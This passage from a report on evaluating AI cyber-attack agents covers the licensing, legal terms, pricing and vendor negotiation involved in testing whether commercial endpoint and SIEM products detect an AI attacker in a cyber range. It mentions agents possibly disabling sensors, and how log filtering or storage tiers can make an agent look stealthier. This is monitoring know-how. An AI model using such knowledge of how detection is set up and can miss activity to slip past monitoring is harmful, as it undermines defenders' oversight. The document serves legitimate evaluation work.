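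Palo Alto Networks forbids its customers to publish such a test, so SE Labs probably had a separate arrangement with it. SE Labs says its partners get consultancy after the test, access to detailed data and, where appropriate, permission to use award logos in their marketing. These benefits help to explain why vendors consent, though the arrangement favours those that expect to do well. SE Labs doesn't partner with organisations that refuse to engage with its testing.

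AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, likewise works mainly with vendors that join its yearly test series. It lets them configure their business products and publishes how the settings differ from the defaults. In its tests of endpoint detection and response products, it has published some results under labels such as "Vendor A". An AI assessor could offer a reluctant vendor the same anonymity, as long as the vendor agrees in writing to the publication of its anonymous result.

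An assessor who hires such a laboratory may still lack the permission it needs. If the assessor buys the product and pays the laboratory to test it, Palo Alto Networks' ban covers the laboratory's results too. If the laboratory uses its own arrangement with the vendor, that arrangement may cover only its usual method and its own report. The assessor should ask to see the permission, or at least have the laboratory confirm in writing that it covers an AI attacker, the client's publication and the sharing of transcripts with the model's developer. SE Labs also runs private tests for organisations that are choosing a product, but these are of little use to an institute that wants to inform the public.

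The assessor still has to check the laboratory's figures. According to the text of the Cortex XDR report, the testers used 556 ransomware files, but the results table lists 742 threats detected and blocked. A client with the record for each run could find the cause of such a difference before publishing.

### The AMTSO testing standard

AMTSO, the industry body that NSS Labs once sued, has rules for how testers and vendors should handle a public test. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) lists employees of CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, SE Labs and AV-Comparatives among its contributors. Version 1.3 has since replaced the 2019 edition, so testers should check the details against the newer version.

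Under the 2019 rules, a tester sends vendors a test plan, or posts it on AMTSO's website, between two months and five business days before the test starts. AMTSO counts only Monday to Thursday as business days. The plan covers the purpose, the types of threat, the method, the product settings, the scoring and the evidence that vendors will receive. Vendors may ask the tester to leave their product out, but the tester can refuse unless the plan offers an opt-out.

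A vendor can then choose to become a Participant, at no extra charge. A Participant may check how the tester has configured its product and publish a comment on the results. In return, it must disclose any feature it knows prevents accurate testing, any unusual difference between the test version and the customer version, and any conflict of interest. A vendor that doesn't become a Participant is called Included, and the tester may still test its product.

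AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) records a test for which the laboratory MRG Effitas gave notice on 20 May, started on 26 May and published on 24 August. Only Avast and Avira became Participants. The other six vendors, including Microsoft, ESET and Bitdefender, were Included, although they may have dealt with the laboratory in other ways. AMTSO confirmed that the test followed version 1.3 of its rules. Six days' notice would have been too short under the 2019 rules, which suggests that the newer version counts the notice period differently.

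Vendors could comment on the test from the day of the notice until publication, and again until 1 September. Under AMTSO's *Standards Commentary Phase 2 (non-members)*, a vendor can't change its final comment after submitting it. AMTSO is only required to publish official comments from Participants. An assessor outside AMTSO could copy this system to give vendors a right of reply.

None of this gives the tester a licence. Participants promise not to interfere with the use of "legally obtained" products, but it is unclear whether a copy counts as legally obtained if its licence forbids the test. Included vendors have not made this promise at all. An assessor might reasonably argue that a Participant can't promise not to interfere and then enforce its publication ban, but it would be much safer to have the vendor waive the ban when it signs up as a Participant.

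Under the standard, a vendor that knows a test is under way may not change its product specifically to affect the result, for instance by tuning a feature to a known test environment. Licences don't address deliberate changes like these. Routine updates are still allowed. An AI assessor could put the same rule in its agreement with the vendor, because detections built from the first runs could otherwise distort the results of later ones.

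Other parts fit AI tests less well. AMTSO advises testers to use test cases that they can give to vendors for checking, or to supply enough evidence for vendors to verify the result and fix the weakness. An institute that wants to keep its test range secret, or has promised to protect an unreleased model, can provide only part of this. The standard allows it to remove sensitive details from the logs, but the vendor may then be unable to work out why its product missed the attack. A body that commissions a laboratory can act as the tester itself, which would let a government institute decide what to release.

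AMTSO's *Documents* page lists guidelines, adopted on 2 September 2026, for testing agentic security products. Testing an ordinary endpoint product against an AI attacker is a different case, so assessors should not treat the guidelines as written for it.

### Academic studies and products without a ban

Academics have published results for named endpoint products too. In 2021 George Karantzas and Constantinos Patsakis ran simulated attacks against products from several leading vendors and reported that the products failed to prevent or record most of them. The study shows that a journal was willing to publish such results, but it is weaker evidence that the licences allowed them, since journals don't normally check a tester's software contracts. Before relying on it, it would be worth asking the two researchers which terms applied to each product and what the vendors had agreed to. The products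 have changed a great deal since, so the detection results are out of date.

Researchers can avoid the licence problem by analysing results that others have published with the vendors' consent. Shen and colleagues did this in 2024 with MITRE's evaluations. Researchers can use this approach to compare products on known attacks, but not to find out what a new AI model would do.

The last option is to choose a product whose terms don't forbid publication. Among SIEMs, Splunk qualifies if the assessor has no competitive purpose. Elastic is worth considering for an endpoint product because the Elastic License 2.0, which covers much of the software that customers run on their own machines, has no publication ban. Elastic's paid subscriptions and cloud service have separate terms, which the assessor should read before using either. Wazuh, an open source tool that monitors computers and collects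 their logs, is another candidate.

Choosing a product this way limits what the test can show. A result against Elastic's software gives useful evidence about a product that companies use, but little about how CrowdStrike's would have done. Choosing this way also adds to the unfairness that Wheeler described, which an assessor can reduce by explaining the choice in the report.

### Government versions of the terms

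Vendors often adapt their contracts for public buyers. The US versions change the rules on disputes, liability and freedom of information, but they usually keep the publication ban.

| Version | Publication ban | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, US federal schedule, form dated April 2021 | Survives in 3.3(ix) | A CrowdStrike-signed order that identifies the clause, or federal law that conflicts with it |
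| CrowdStrike, UK G-Cloud 14, April 2024 | Survives in 3.3(ix) with the same wording | The same kind of order, or a conflicting term in the government's contract |
| SentinelOne, US government edition, undated | Survives in 3(xi) | A SentinelOne-signed agreement that refers to the contract and replaces the specific term |
| Palo Alto Networks, February 2025 licence, for US government users | Survives in 2c(vi) | An amendment with both sides' signatures |
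| Splunk, US federal terms, 2024 | None among the use restrictions in section 7 | No override needed, but the rule against monitoring for competitive purposes remains |

The US government edition of SentinelOne's *Master Subscription Agreement* also bans efficacy tests, with the same narrow exception. A public sector addendum, which takes precedence over the rest of the contract, covers federal, state and local bodies, and American universities and hospitals that receive public funding. The addendum still excludes breaches of the licence restrictions from the usual liability cap, so public customers should assume that those restrictions bind them.

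The government edition makes retaliation harder. SentinelOne must bring its complaint under the Contract Disputes Act and keep providing the product until the dispute is settled, whereas its standard terms let it end the contract at once. CrowdStrike's federal terms impose a similar duty, but the company can still temporarily suspend a customer for breaking the restrictions.

Under CrowdStrike's federal terms, federal law takes precedence, so an agency with a legal duty to publish its findings could argue that the ban doesn't apply to it. A general wish to inform the public probably wouldn't be enough. If the two sides can't agree on terms that meet the government's needs, the federal terms require the government to stop using the product, which would end the test.

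CrowdStrike also lets federal customers release confidential information when the Freedom of Information Act requires it, after giving the company notice and a chance to comment. A journalist's request might therefore lead to the release of an alert count that the agency could not have published on its own. Researchers can't rely on this when planning a publication, because the act exempts confidential commercial information and CrowdStrike would probably invoke that exemption.

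Under G-Cloud, the British government's framework for buying cloud services, the government's contract prevails over the supplier's terms only where the two conflict. A contract that doesn't mention benchmark results doesn't conflict with a ban on publishing them, so the ban still applies. The buyer has to write permission to publish into the order form and, to satisfy CrowdStrike's rule, get CrowdStrike to sign it. That is harder when buying through a reseller, because the reseller normally signs the G-Cloud contract instead of CrowdStrike.

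Splunk's federal terms govern the purchase regardless of any terms shown during installation, so a script that accepts the licence on every rebuild doesn't change the contract. Other public buyers could ask for the same clause. Splunk uses these terms only for federal agencies and other eligible buyers, so most universities and all foreign governments should expect the general terms.

### Why a vulnerability disclosure policy is not enough

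Many security vendors publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells researchers how to look for and report security flaws in the vendor's software. The vendor typically promises not to sue researchers who follow the rules, but this promise does not necessarily give them permission to publish a test of the product.

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit, such as a bug that lets an ordinary user switch off the sensor. A missed detection usually isn't one, because every product misses some attacks even when it works as designed. Vendors often exclude missed detections from their vulnerability disclosure policies, in which case the promise not to sue doesn't cover a test that measures them. Even when a policy applies, it normally lets a researcher describe a particular flaw once the vendor has had time to fix it. An alert rate of 30% has no single fix, so no event would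 start or end the waiting period.

The policy is still useful if an AI agent finds a real flaw in the product during a run. The assessor should report the flaw through the vendor's usual channel, separately from its request to publish the test results. It should read the policy first, because some programmes require everything in a submission to be kept secret, which might include the run records that the assessor wants to publish.

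### Choosing a route

For a government institute with time to plan, the following order should work:

1. Decide whether the finding depends on a particular commercial product. If the question is only whether monitoring would notice the agent, use a product without a publication ban and start.
2. If it does depend on one, find out which version of the terms would apply and ask at least two vendors for permission at the same time. Don't accept a trial while waiting, because that means accepting the standard terms.
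3. Ask for a signed amendment if the institute can configure the product itself. If it needs the vendor's engineers, propose a cooperation agreement and list the figures it will publish.
4. Set a deadline well before the model arrives. If no vendor has signed by then, use the product without a ban, or ask a commercial laboratory whether its existing permission covers the work.

The institute should try to make the agreement cover tests of several models. Three months of negotiation is hard to justify for testing one model, but the same work could allow two years of tests.

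A university group has less bargaining power and often a fixed thesis or conference deadline. It should probably design the study around a product without a ban, and add a bigger vendor's product if it gets permission. Ethics committee approval doesn't change the licence. Any request to a vendor should come from the university's research contracts office, and no student should install the product until both sides have signed. A group that gets no answer can still analyse MITRE's published results.

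For a contractor testing a model for an AI developer, the main question is who will publish the results. If the developer wants to include them in its own report on the model, the vendor's permission must name the developer and cover its access to transcripts and its use of them to improve the model. The contractor should also check early whether the vendor could refuse permission on the grounds that either company is a competitor.

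The contractor will rarely have time to negotiate after the developer sends the model, so it should set up a standing agreement with one vendor in advance, or have the developer do so. It should also keep a range ready with a product whose terms contain no ban. If neither is available, agreeing to keep the results private may not be enough, because SentinelOne restricts the test itself. The contractor should then leave the endpoint product out of the range and tell its client that the test can't show whether a defender would have noticed the agent.

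## What endpoint and logging licences cost at the scale of a range

An assessor with permission to test and publish still has to buy enough of the product to run the test. Vendors set prices for companies that protect the same machines all year, but a cyber range may run a thousand machines for a week and then none for months. The same experiment can therefore cost a few hundred dollars or several hundred thousand, depending mostly on the unit the vendor charges for.

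### What vendors charge for

Most endpoint vendors charge per device per year. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Complete Next-Gen MDR* (2026), a price list for British public buyers, gives £240 a year for each endpoint. This covers a managed service in which CrowdStrike's analysts watch the alerts and respond, so the software alone should cost less. Support above the basic level adds 12% to 25%.

SIEM vendors mostly charge for log volume, but a price "per gigabyte" can mean two different things. Splunk has traditionally sold daily capacity, which the customer chooses in advance and pays for all year, whether or not it is used. A Splunk price of $621 per gigabyte therefore buys the right to send one gigabyte every day for a year. Microsoft Sentinel and Elastic's serverless cloud service instead charge once for each gigabyte ingested.

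Splunk also sells by compute, measured in processors on the customer's servers or, in Splunk's cloud, in the company's own unit, the SVC. Splunk's *Fastest Time* describes this "workload pricing" as having no ingest limits and a price that depends on the customer's search activity. It presents daily-volume pricing in the cloud as an option for existing customers and "select deployments", so a new customer may have to buy compute. An assessor can't convert compute units into gigabytes without knowing how many detection searches it will run, and should ask Splunk to size the system before comparing quotes.

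An assessor worried about agents generating a lot of log data might prefer Splunk's entity pricing, which charges per monitored device and doesn't limit data. According to Splunk's *Pricing FAQ*, it is available only to private companies in the Americas, as an annual subscription to the company's Observability Cloud. That excludes government institutes and British contractors. Observability Cloud also monitors system performance, so it does a different job from a SIEM.

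Vendors usually charge separately for storage once the included period ends. Splunk's daily-volume cloud subscriptions include about 90 days of storage, and Sentinel includes the first 90 days in its main tier. Elastic charges for storage from the start. CrowdStrike's endpoint price is based on keeping records for seven days, so an assessor that runs its test in one week and studies the alerts a month later may need longer retention.

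### List prices in 2026

The Splunk prices below exclude VAT and come from the *GCloud 15 Price List*, published in January 2026 by the British reseller Somerford Associates. Microsoft publishes its Sentinel pricing rules and a price calculator. The security company UnderDefense recorded the resulting dollar prices for the eastern United States on 20 October 2026, and the licensing consultancy Redress Compliance gives the same figures for September. Elastic lists its prices as "as low as" figures, so small customers pay more.

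| Product | What the price buys | List price | As of | Minimums and allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk Enterprise, on the customer's servers | 1 GB a day for a year | $2,277 for a 1 GB licence; $621 from 1,000 GB a day | January 2026 | Smallest paid licence 1 GB a day |
| Splunk Cloud | 1 GB a day for a year | $2,049.30 at 5 GB a day; $822.25 from 1,000 GB a day | January 2026 | Smallest subscription 5 GB a day |
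| Splunk Cloud by compute | 1 SVC for a year | $10,205.10; $9,354.10 from 50 SVCs | January 2026 | No ingest limit |
| Microsoft Sentinel, pay as you go | 1 GB | $4.30 | October 2026 | Up to 5 MB per user per day free; 90 days' storage included |
| Microsoft Sentinel, commitment tier | 100 GB a day | $296 a day | October 2026 | 31 days before the customer can reduce it |
| Microsoft Sentinel data lake | 1 GB | From $0.05 | October 2026 | Searches cost extra |
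| Elastic Security Serverless, Essentials | 1 GB ingested, plus 1 GB stored for a month | From $0.09, plus from $0.017 | In force since November 2025 | 50 GB of outbound data free |
| CrowdStrike managed SIEM upgrade | 1 GB a day of other companies' data for a year | £1,900 | January 2026 | SIEM subscription costs extra; two-year term |

Splunk's platform price does not include Enterprise Security, which turns the platform into a SIEM. The cheaper edition of Enterprise Security adds $155.25 per daily gigabyte at the 1,000 GB level on the customer's own servers, and $465.75 in the cloud. A range that needs automated responses could add Splunk SOAR, which starts at $86,250 a year for 25 events a day on the customer's servers. Splunk's free licence is of little use for a range because it has long been limited to 500 MB a day and leaves out alerting.

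Microsoft's free data allowance is of little use to a range. According to Redress Compliance, it comes with the Microsoft 365 E5 licence and covers only named types of Microsoft data. A range with 50 invented employees, each with that licence, would get 250 MB a day. It is more useful that Microsoft ingests alerts and incidents from Defender, its security suite, for free. An assessor that only needs to count Defender alerts can send them to Sentinel at no charge and keep the raw logs elsewhere.

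CrowdStrike's SIEM is the hardest to price from public documents. Softcat's *CrowdStrike Falcon Next Gen SIEM*, a British catalogue entry, lists it at "£2,000 a unit" but doesn't define the unit. CDW's *Falcon Next-Gen SIEM Additional Ingestion*, a Canadian listing, offers two years of extra capacity for $4,994.99 and also omits the unit. Both prices would make sense for one gigabyte a day, but a buyer should get the unit in writing before setting a budget.

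### How much log data a test produces

An assessor needs two figures, the total volume and the daily peak:

total volume = runs × hosts × GB per host per day × days per run

daily peak = runs at the same time × hosts × GB per host per day

Suppose the assessor plans 100 runs of one day each on a network of 50 hosts, and each host produces 1 GB of logs a day. The runs produce 5,000 GB in total. If 20 copies of the network run at once, the test takes five days and the SIEM receives 1,000 GB a day.

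A vendor that charges by ingestion bills for the 5,000 GB. A vendor that sells daily capacity bills for the 1,000 GB peak every day for a year, or 365,000 GB, of which the assessor would use about 1.4%.

One gigabyte per host is an assumption. Vendors rarely publish measured volumes, and a figure from an office network would not describe a machine under attack by an AI agent. Volume also depends on the machine's role and how detailed its logging is, so the table shows the cost of the same 100 runs at a tenth and at five times the assumed volume.

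| Scheme | 0.1 GB per host per day (500 GB, peak 100) | 1 GB (5,000 GB, peak 1,000) | 5 GB (25,000 GB, peak 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk Cloud, one year | $101,200 | $822,250 | $3,823,750 |
| Splunk Enterprise, one year | $75,900 | $621,000 | $2,875,000 |
| Splunk Enterprise, test licence for one year | $18,975 | $155,250 | $718,750 |
| Splunk Enterprise, 30-day licence | $7,590 | $62,100 | $287,500 |
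| Microsoft Sentinel, pay as you go | $2,150 | $21,500 | $107,500 |
| Elastic Essentials, at its lowest prices, with one month's storage | $54 | $535 | $2,675 |

The Splunk rows exclude Enterprise Security and, for Splunk Enterprise, the servers. The Elastic row is a minimum, because it uses Elastic's lowest rates, which apply only to the largest volumes.

Splunk's annual licence costs the assessor $124 for each gigabyte actually sent. A company that filled the same licence every day would pay about $1.70 per gigabyte, well under half of Sentinel's pay-as-you-go price. With Enterprise Security included, the Splunk licence is cheaper than Sentinel only if the range runs at its peak for more than about 180 days a year. An institute that tests models continuously could reach that level, but one that tests for four weeks a year will not.

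Model usage for 100 runs would cost about $16,800, a little less than the Sentinel bill. This assumes GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run on Zero Energy. If runs last 15.4 hours, as they did on Zero Energy, and the assessor shuts each network down when the agent finishes, the 100 runs would produce about 3,200 GB, and the Sentinel bill would fall to about $13,800.

Before signing an agreement, an assessor should build one copy of the network, leave it idle for a day, then run an agent in it for a day, and compare the log volumes. Both figures should come from the vendor's usage page, because the size of the stored logs can be misleading. Elastic measures billed volume after its software has added fields to each record and before compression, and warns that this exceeds the size its own index reports.

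### Machines that exist for one day

The example needs 1,000 machines at a time. But the assessor resets every machine between runs. If each one enrols again as a new device, the vendor's console may hold 5,000 device records by the end of the week.

Vendors seldom state in their public terms how they count machines that are deleted and rebuilt. SentinelOne defines an endpoint as any physical or virtual computing device or environment that can process data, including containers, but the definition has no rule for rebuilt machines. Palo Alto Networks forbids customers from moving software licensed for one device, physical or virtual, to another without written authority, but it is unclear whether a rebuilt virtual machine is the same device. Softcat mentions a CrowdStrike dashboard that tracks sensor use, including "on-demand usage" for short-lived workloads, which suggests that CrowdStrike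 measures such machines separately but doesn't show how it bills them.

The rule for counting endpoints can change the bill a hundredfold. At £240 per endpoint, counting the peak of 1,000 machines gives £240,000 a year, and counting every device record gives £1.2 million. The yearly average is only 14 machines, so under that rule the buyer would pay £12,000 for the 50 endpoints on which CrowdStrike bases its price. CrowdStrike also assumes a two-year term, which doubles all three figures.

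An assessor can reduce the number of records by taking its snapshot after the sensor has enrolled, so that each reset restores a machine with its old identity. Each of the 1,000 machines would then enrol once and serve five runs. But the vendor's cloud would keep data from that machine's earlier runs, which makes it more likely that one run affects the next. Fresh enrolment is better for the experiment, so the assessor should ask the vendor to agree in the order to count only machines running at the same time. Deleting old records from the console might also work, if the vendor confirms that this frees the licences.

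Elastic stopped charging per endpoint in March 2026, arguing in its announcement that per-endpoint pricing discourages customers from protecting all their systems. Its customers now pay only for the alerts and telemetry that their endpoints send. Elastic's price page still mentions a per-asset price for endpoint protection, so a buyer should ask Elastic to confirm in the quote that there is none. Resistance to tampering, which matters if the agent may try to disable the sensor, comes only with the more expensive Complete tier. That tier would raise the example's minimum price from $535 to $645.

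### Overage, and how a noisy agent causes it

Under its 2025 terms, if a customer exceeds its capacity, Splunk may invoice it at the list price then in effect, without any discount the customer negotiated. Splunk may bill the customer directly even if the customer bought through a reseller. It can require a signed statement that the customer is within its limits, and can inspect software on the customer's own servers up to once a year. The terms do not specify whether Splunk would charge for a day's capacity or a year's after a one-day excess.

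Splunk gives its cloud customers more room. Its August 2026 product terms let those with daily-volume subscriptions exceed their volume "periodically", within a separate policy that the assessor should read before planning a five-day peak. Splunk sells cloud storage in 500 GB blocks, and the list price rises from $690 to $828 for customers that run over.

Palo Alto Networks compares purchased and actual use every month or quarter and charges for any excess at its current list prices. Within 20 days of the overuse, the customer must issue a purchase order that it can't cancel. If checks are quarterly, the customer may not learn of the overuse until after that deadline. Palo Alto Networks may cut off customers that don't pay, except public bodies.

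SentinelOne charges for extra units at the unit price in the customer's existing order, so any negotiated discount still applies, but it may bill for them for the rest of the subscription. An assessor with a 12-month subscription for 50 endpoints that runs 1,000 for five days in the second month could have to pay for the extra 950 for another ten months. SentinelOne gives no refund if usage later falls, and it charges 3% a month on late payments, which could be expensive for a public body that is slow to process invoices.

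Exceeding the limit also breaks the contract. Both Splunk and Palo Alto Networks list it among the use restrictions that carry no cap on liability. The vendor will normally just want payment, but an assessor negotiating over publication shouldn't give it a second complaint.

Microsoft and Elastic bill extra volume as ordinary use. Microsoft charges for anything above a commitment tier at that tier's rate. Elastic advertises no monthly overages, which also means its pricing doesn't cap the bill.

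A careless agent can produce the excess. If it tries all 65,535 ports on each of 50 hosts, and something in the network logs a 500-byte record for every attempt, one scan produces 1.6 GB of logs. Repeating the scan from ten compromised machines adds 16 GB to a 50 GB day, and if all 20 parallel agents do the same, the SIEM receives about 330 GB more than planned. That costs about $1,400 at Sentinel's pay-as-you-go price. If Splunk billed it as a year of extra capacity at $621 per daily gigabyte, it would cost about $203,000.

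The bill therefore depends partly on the result the assessor wants to measure, since a noisy model costs more to test than a quiet one. An assessor that buys only enough capacity for a quiet model will exceed it on the runs where detection matters most. A hard daily limit on collection is a poor solution, because the SIEM would stop receiving logs halfway through the noisiest runs and might record fewer alerts for a loud attacker than for a careful one. It is safer to buy about a third more capacity than the pilot run needed and to have someone on call who can delay the next batch of runs without interrupting those in progress.

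### What each saving costs the experiment

Running fewer networks at once is much cheaper under daily-capacity pricing. With four in parallel, the 100 runs take 25 days and peak log volume falls to 200 GB a day. A 30-day Splunk licence for that volume lists at $14,674, compared with $62,100 for 20 networks, and the endpoint licence covers 200 machines instead of 1,000. But an assessor may not have access to an unreleased model for 25 days, and the vendor has more time to update its product between the first run and the last.

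Under pay-as-you-go pricing, running fewer networks at a time saves nothing by itself. Sentinel customers can save by matching a commitment tier exactly. Running two networks at a time fills the 100 GB tier for 50 days and costs $14,800, about 31% less than paying as they go. Running 20 at a time on that tier would cost $22,496, slightly more than having no commitment, because the customer must pay for the full 31 days. Each commitment applies to a single workspace, Microsoft's term for a separate store of logs. Giving every copy of the network its own workspace is a good way to keep runs apart, but an assessor that does so can't combine their volumes to qualify. Faster tests can cost slightly less on Elastic, because its volume discounts start again each month and a test that runs across the end of a month can cost more than one that doesn't.

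An assessor that only needs to know whether a SIEM detects an attack, and needs no live response, can store the logs inside the range and send them to the SIEM at a steady rate. Spread over 30 days, 5,000 GB is about 167 GB a day, and a 30-day Splunk licence for that volume lists at about $12,700, even though all 20 networks ran at once. The assessor then cannot measure how quickly the SIEM would have raised an alert, and no defender, human or automated, can act on the alerts during the run. The detection rules must also use the time each event occurred, not the time it arrived, or they will miss sequences that the delay has spread out.

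Short licences suit a range, but vendors charge more per day for them. Splunk's "capacity on demand" licences last 30, 90 or 120 days, and 30 days cost a tenth of the annual price. The price list has no such option for Enterprise Security, so the assessor should ask whether Splunk will sell it for the same periods and whether a buyer needs an annual licence first. Short terms also put evidence at risk, because Splunk gives hosted customers 30 days after a subscription ends to retrieve their data and then deletes it. The assessor should export the logs and alerts before the term ends, because the vendor may dispute the results months later.

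Splunk's test and development licences cost a quarter of the production price, but Splunk may end them at any time without notice unless the order provides otherwise. Losing Splunk in the middle of 100 runs would cost more than the cheaper licence saved, so the order should remove that termination right.

Filtering reduces the bill in proportion to the data the assessor discards. Elastic lets customers choose which telemetry to collect in the endpoint policy. Splunk sells a processor that can filter data before storage, but it charges $125.93 a year for each daily gigabyte, so filtering 1,000 GB a day would cost about $126,000 a year before any savings. A simple filter on the range's own log forwarders does much the same job for free.

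Filtering is risky because a detection rule can't match a record that was filtered out, and the assessor may not know beforehand which records a new kind of attacker will leave. The assessor should write one filter before the first run and use it for every model, since a filter written after watching one model's logs may remove records the next model leaves. The assessor should also keep an unfiltered copy, which at 5,000 GB would fit on one large hard disk and could be used later to check whether the missing records would have changed the result.

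Cheaper tiers store the data where the live detection rules don't run. Moving 3,000 of the 5,000 GB into Sentinel's data lake would cut the bill from $21,500 to about $8,750, plus the cost of any searches. Microsoft recommends the lake for network, firewall and proxy logs, and the main tier for identity logs and endpoint alerts. An agent that moves between machines leaves much of its trail in the network logs, so this split could make it look stealthier than it would at a company that analyses all its logs. Many companies follow Microsoft's advice, though, so the split can be realistic if the assessor states it.

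Splunk offers a similar discount on records of DNS lookups and network flows, charging $242.88 instead of $733.70 per daily gigabyte at the 200 GB level, with a 100 GB minimum. If those records made up 300 of the 1,000 GB a day, the annual licence would fall from $621,000 to about $524,000. Unlike the data lake, this licence keeps the records in Splunk itself. Splunk's cloud customers can also search logs in another company's cloud storage, at $345 for every 10,000 GB scanned. That is a cheap way to review finished runs, but it doesn't replace live detection.

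Running the SIEM on the assessor's own machines cuts the Splunk list price, including Enterprise Security, from $1,288,000 to $776,250 a year at 1,000 GB a day. UnderDefense notes that self-managed Elastic is free to download, with a paid edition sold by quote. Self-hosting also avoids an outbound connection from the range and, in Elastic's case, the separate terms of its cloud service. However, the assessor has to supply the servers and the skill to run them. Somerford charges £1,250 a day for its engineers, so ten days would cost more than half the example's whole Sentinel bill. If the installation is badly tuned, the vendor can also fairly object to the result. The free edition of Elastic may lack detection features that paying customers use, in which case the test measures a weaker product than theirs.

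Installing the endpoint product on only some machines saves money under nearly every licensing scheme. An assessor could cover the servers and leave out 30 of the 50 hosts, which would cut the peak from 1,000 licences to 400. Real networks also have unmonitored machines, but the result would depend heavily on whether the AI agent happened to pass through a monitored one. The assessor would need more runs to get a stable alert rate, which would use up part of the saving.

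When a test uses a commercial SIEM that charges for daily capacity, the assessor can usually save the most by agreeing a fixed price for the whole test before it starts. No vendor in the table lists such a price, so the assessor has to ask for one, using figures from the pilot run. The price should cover a stated number of gigabytes and simultaneous machines, with a margin for noise, and the vendor should agree not to bill overage or stop collecting data during the test. Asking also reveals the test dates to the vendor, which is another reason to copy AMTSO's rule against changing a product for a test.

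## What vendors want in return and how to negotiate it

A vendor that lets an assessor attack its product and publish the outcome takes a commercial risk, and will want something in return. In spring 2026, shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and four other security companies fell by 5% to 11% after the press revealed that Claude Mythos Preview existed. Fortune (2026) attributed the fall to investors' fear that such models could weaken demand for traditional security products. A report that an AI agent got past a named product would give investors a more specific reason to sell that vendor's shares.

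Most vendor requests serve a legitimate interest, such as accuracy or customer safety, but several would also change the results or limit which ones readers see. The assessor has to find contract terms that serve the interest without doing either.

### Vendors choose which tests to join

Vendors freely join and leave MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the main yearly test had 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did the same on 12 September.

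All three gave much the same reason. Selvaraj (2025) wrote in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on product development and its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. SentinelOne (2025) also wanted its engineers to work on other priorities. Palo Alto Networks said it was refocusing its engineering and testing resources, and added that its Cortex XDR product had detected every technique in the previous two rounds.

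Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that the test takes up a lot of vendors' staff time. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), he gave two more reasons for the withdrawals. MITRE may have made the 2025 test too hard, and it had stopped holding a yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives. A product manager at ManageEngine, another vendor, pointed out that MITRE had started recording the number of alerts in 2024, which exposes products that flood analysts with warnings. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, called the test "vendor theater" and said companies spent heavily on it for publicity.

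The three companies did not necessarily expect to do badly. Palo Alto Networks may have had little to gain, since it already had two perfect results and could not improve on them. Weaker vendors have a more obvious reason to leave. In 2024 about two-thirds of participants detected less than half of what they were tested against, and in 2025, with the weaker ones gone, the average was almost 100%, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025). MITRE imitates different attackers each year, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a buyer who saw only the 2025 results would get a very flattering picture of the market.

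Palo Alto Networks still takes part in public testing. It has joined CrowdStrike, Broadcom, Fortinet and Sophos in PIVOT, a six-month programme that SE Labs announced in September 2026, with results due in January 2027. Vendors seem to choose tests based on cost, rules and likely publicity.

If an AI assessor asks four vendors and only one agrees, it should therefore tell its readers about the other three. Any confidentiality agreement signed before talks begin should let the assessor say whom it asked and who declined. The assessor can also make it easier for vendors to agree by asking for little staff time. It needs the vendor's engineers only to check the settings before the first run and the findings after the last, which might take four or five days in total.

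### A veto, or anonymity when the result is poor

The large endpoint vendors' standard terms already amount to a veto, so their first draft of a research licence will probably contain one. Commercial laboratories instead offer anonymity to vendors whose products fall short, which is milder than a veto. AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025) tested 12 products in 50 attack scenarios, and the laboratory certified ten and named them. It let the other two vendors stay anonymous, and both chose to, appearing as "Vendor A" and "Vendor B".

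AV-Comparatives still published the scores of the two anonymous products, 89.7% and 91.7%. Leaving them out would have raised the average only from 96.7% to 97.9%, the average of the ten named products, but the lowest published score would have been 95.3%. AV-Comparatives was less open about its *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026). It listed nine certified products and said that the other vendors received private feedback, but did not say how many there were.

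Leaving out product names matters less to an AI assessor than to a buyer. A buyer wants to know which product missed the attack, while a minister reading the assessment mostly wants to know whether a well-equipped company would notice the model. The assessor can answer that question fairly well without naming the product, for example by reporting that "a leading commercial endpoint product alerted on 12 of 40 runs".

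As with permission to publish, each vendor should decide before the first run whether to be named or anonymous, and the choice should stand whatever the results. Anonymous products should stay in the totals. The assessor also has to remove other details that could identify an anonymous vendor. AV-Comparatives published Vendor A's list price of $300 per device over five years, and a competitor with access to price lists might identify the company from that.

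A rehearsal can protect a vendor from an unfair result without giving it a veto over publication. SE Labs ran a private pilot of PIVOT with six vendors and plans to publish every vendor's full results only in the next round. A rehearsal lets vendors find mistakes in the set-up before the public round, but it also lets a vendor that did badly leave. Cisco and Trend Micro took part in the pilot, but SE Labs does not mention them among the vendors in the public round. Its list may be incomplete, and if they did leave, they may have had other reasons. An AI assessor can avoid this problem by having vendors sign the publication agreement before the rehearsal.

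SE Labs will show its evidence to analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester before it publishes. A vendor that distrusts the assessor's interpretation might accept a similar outside check.

### Advance notice and control of the settings

Vendors want to know in advance which attacks a test will use, and they want to set up their own products. MITRE (2024) told vendors invited to that year's evaluations to expect ransomware and North Korean attacks on Apple computers. Techzine calls the evaluations "a kind of open-book test" and says that some vendors chose settings to match MITRE's criteria, for instance by turning all kinds of background noise into alerts. Those settings would overwhelm a company's analysts.

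For AV-Comparatives' 2025 test, CrowdStrike's product ran with everything enabled at the highest level, "Extra Aggressive", and used early-release versions of its sensor. A company that runs the ordinary version on moderate settings might not get the same result. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek suspects that vendors claiming 100% in MITRE's evaluations did at least one of several things, such as using settings that would be unrealistic in a real network.

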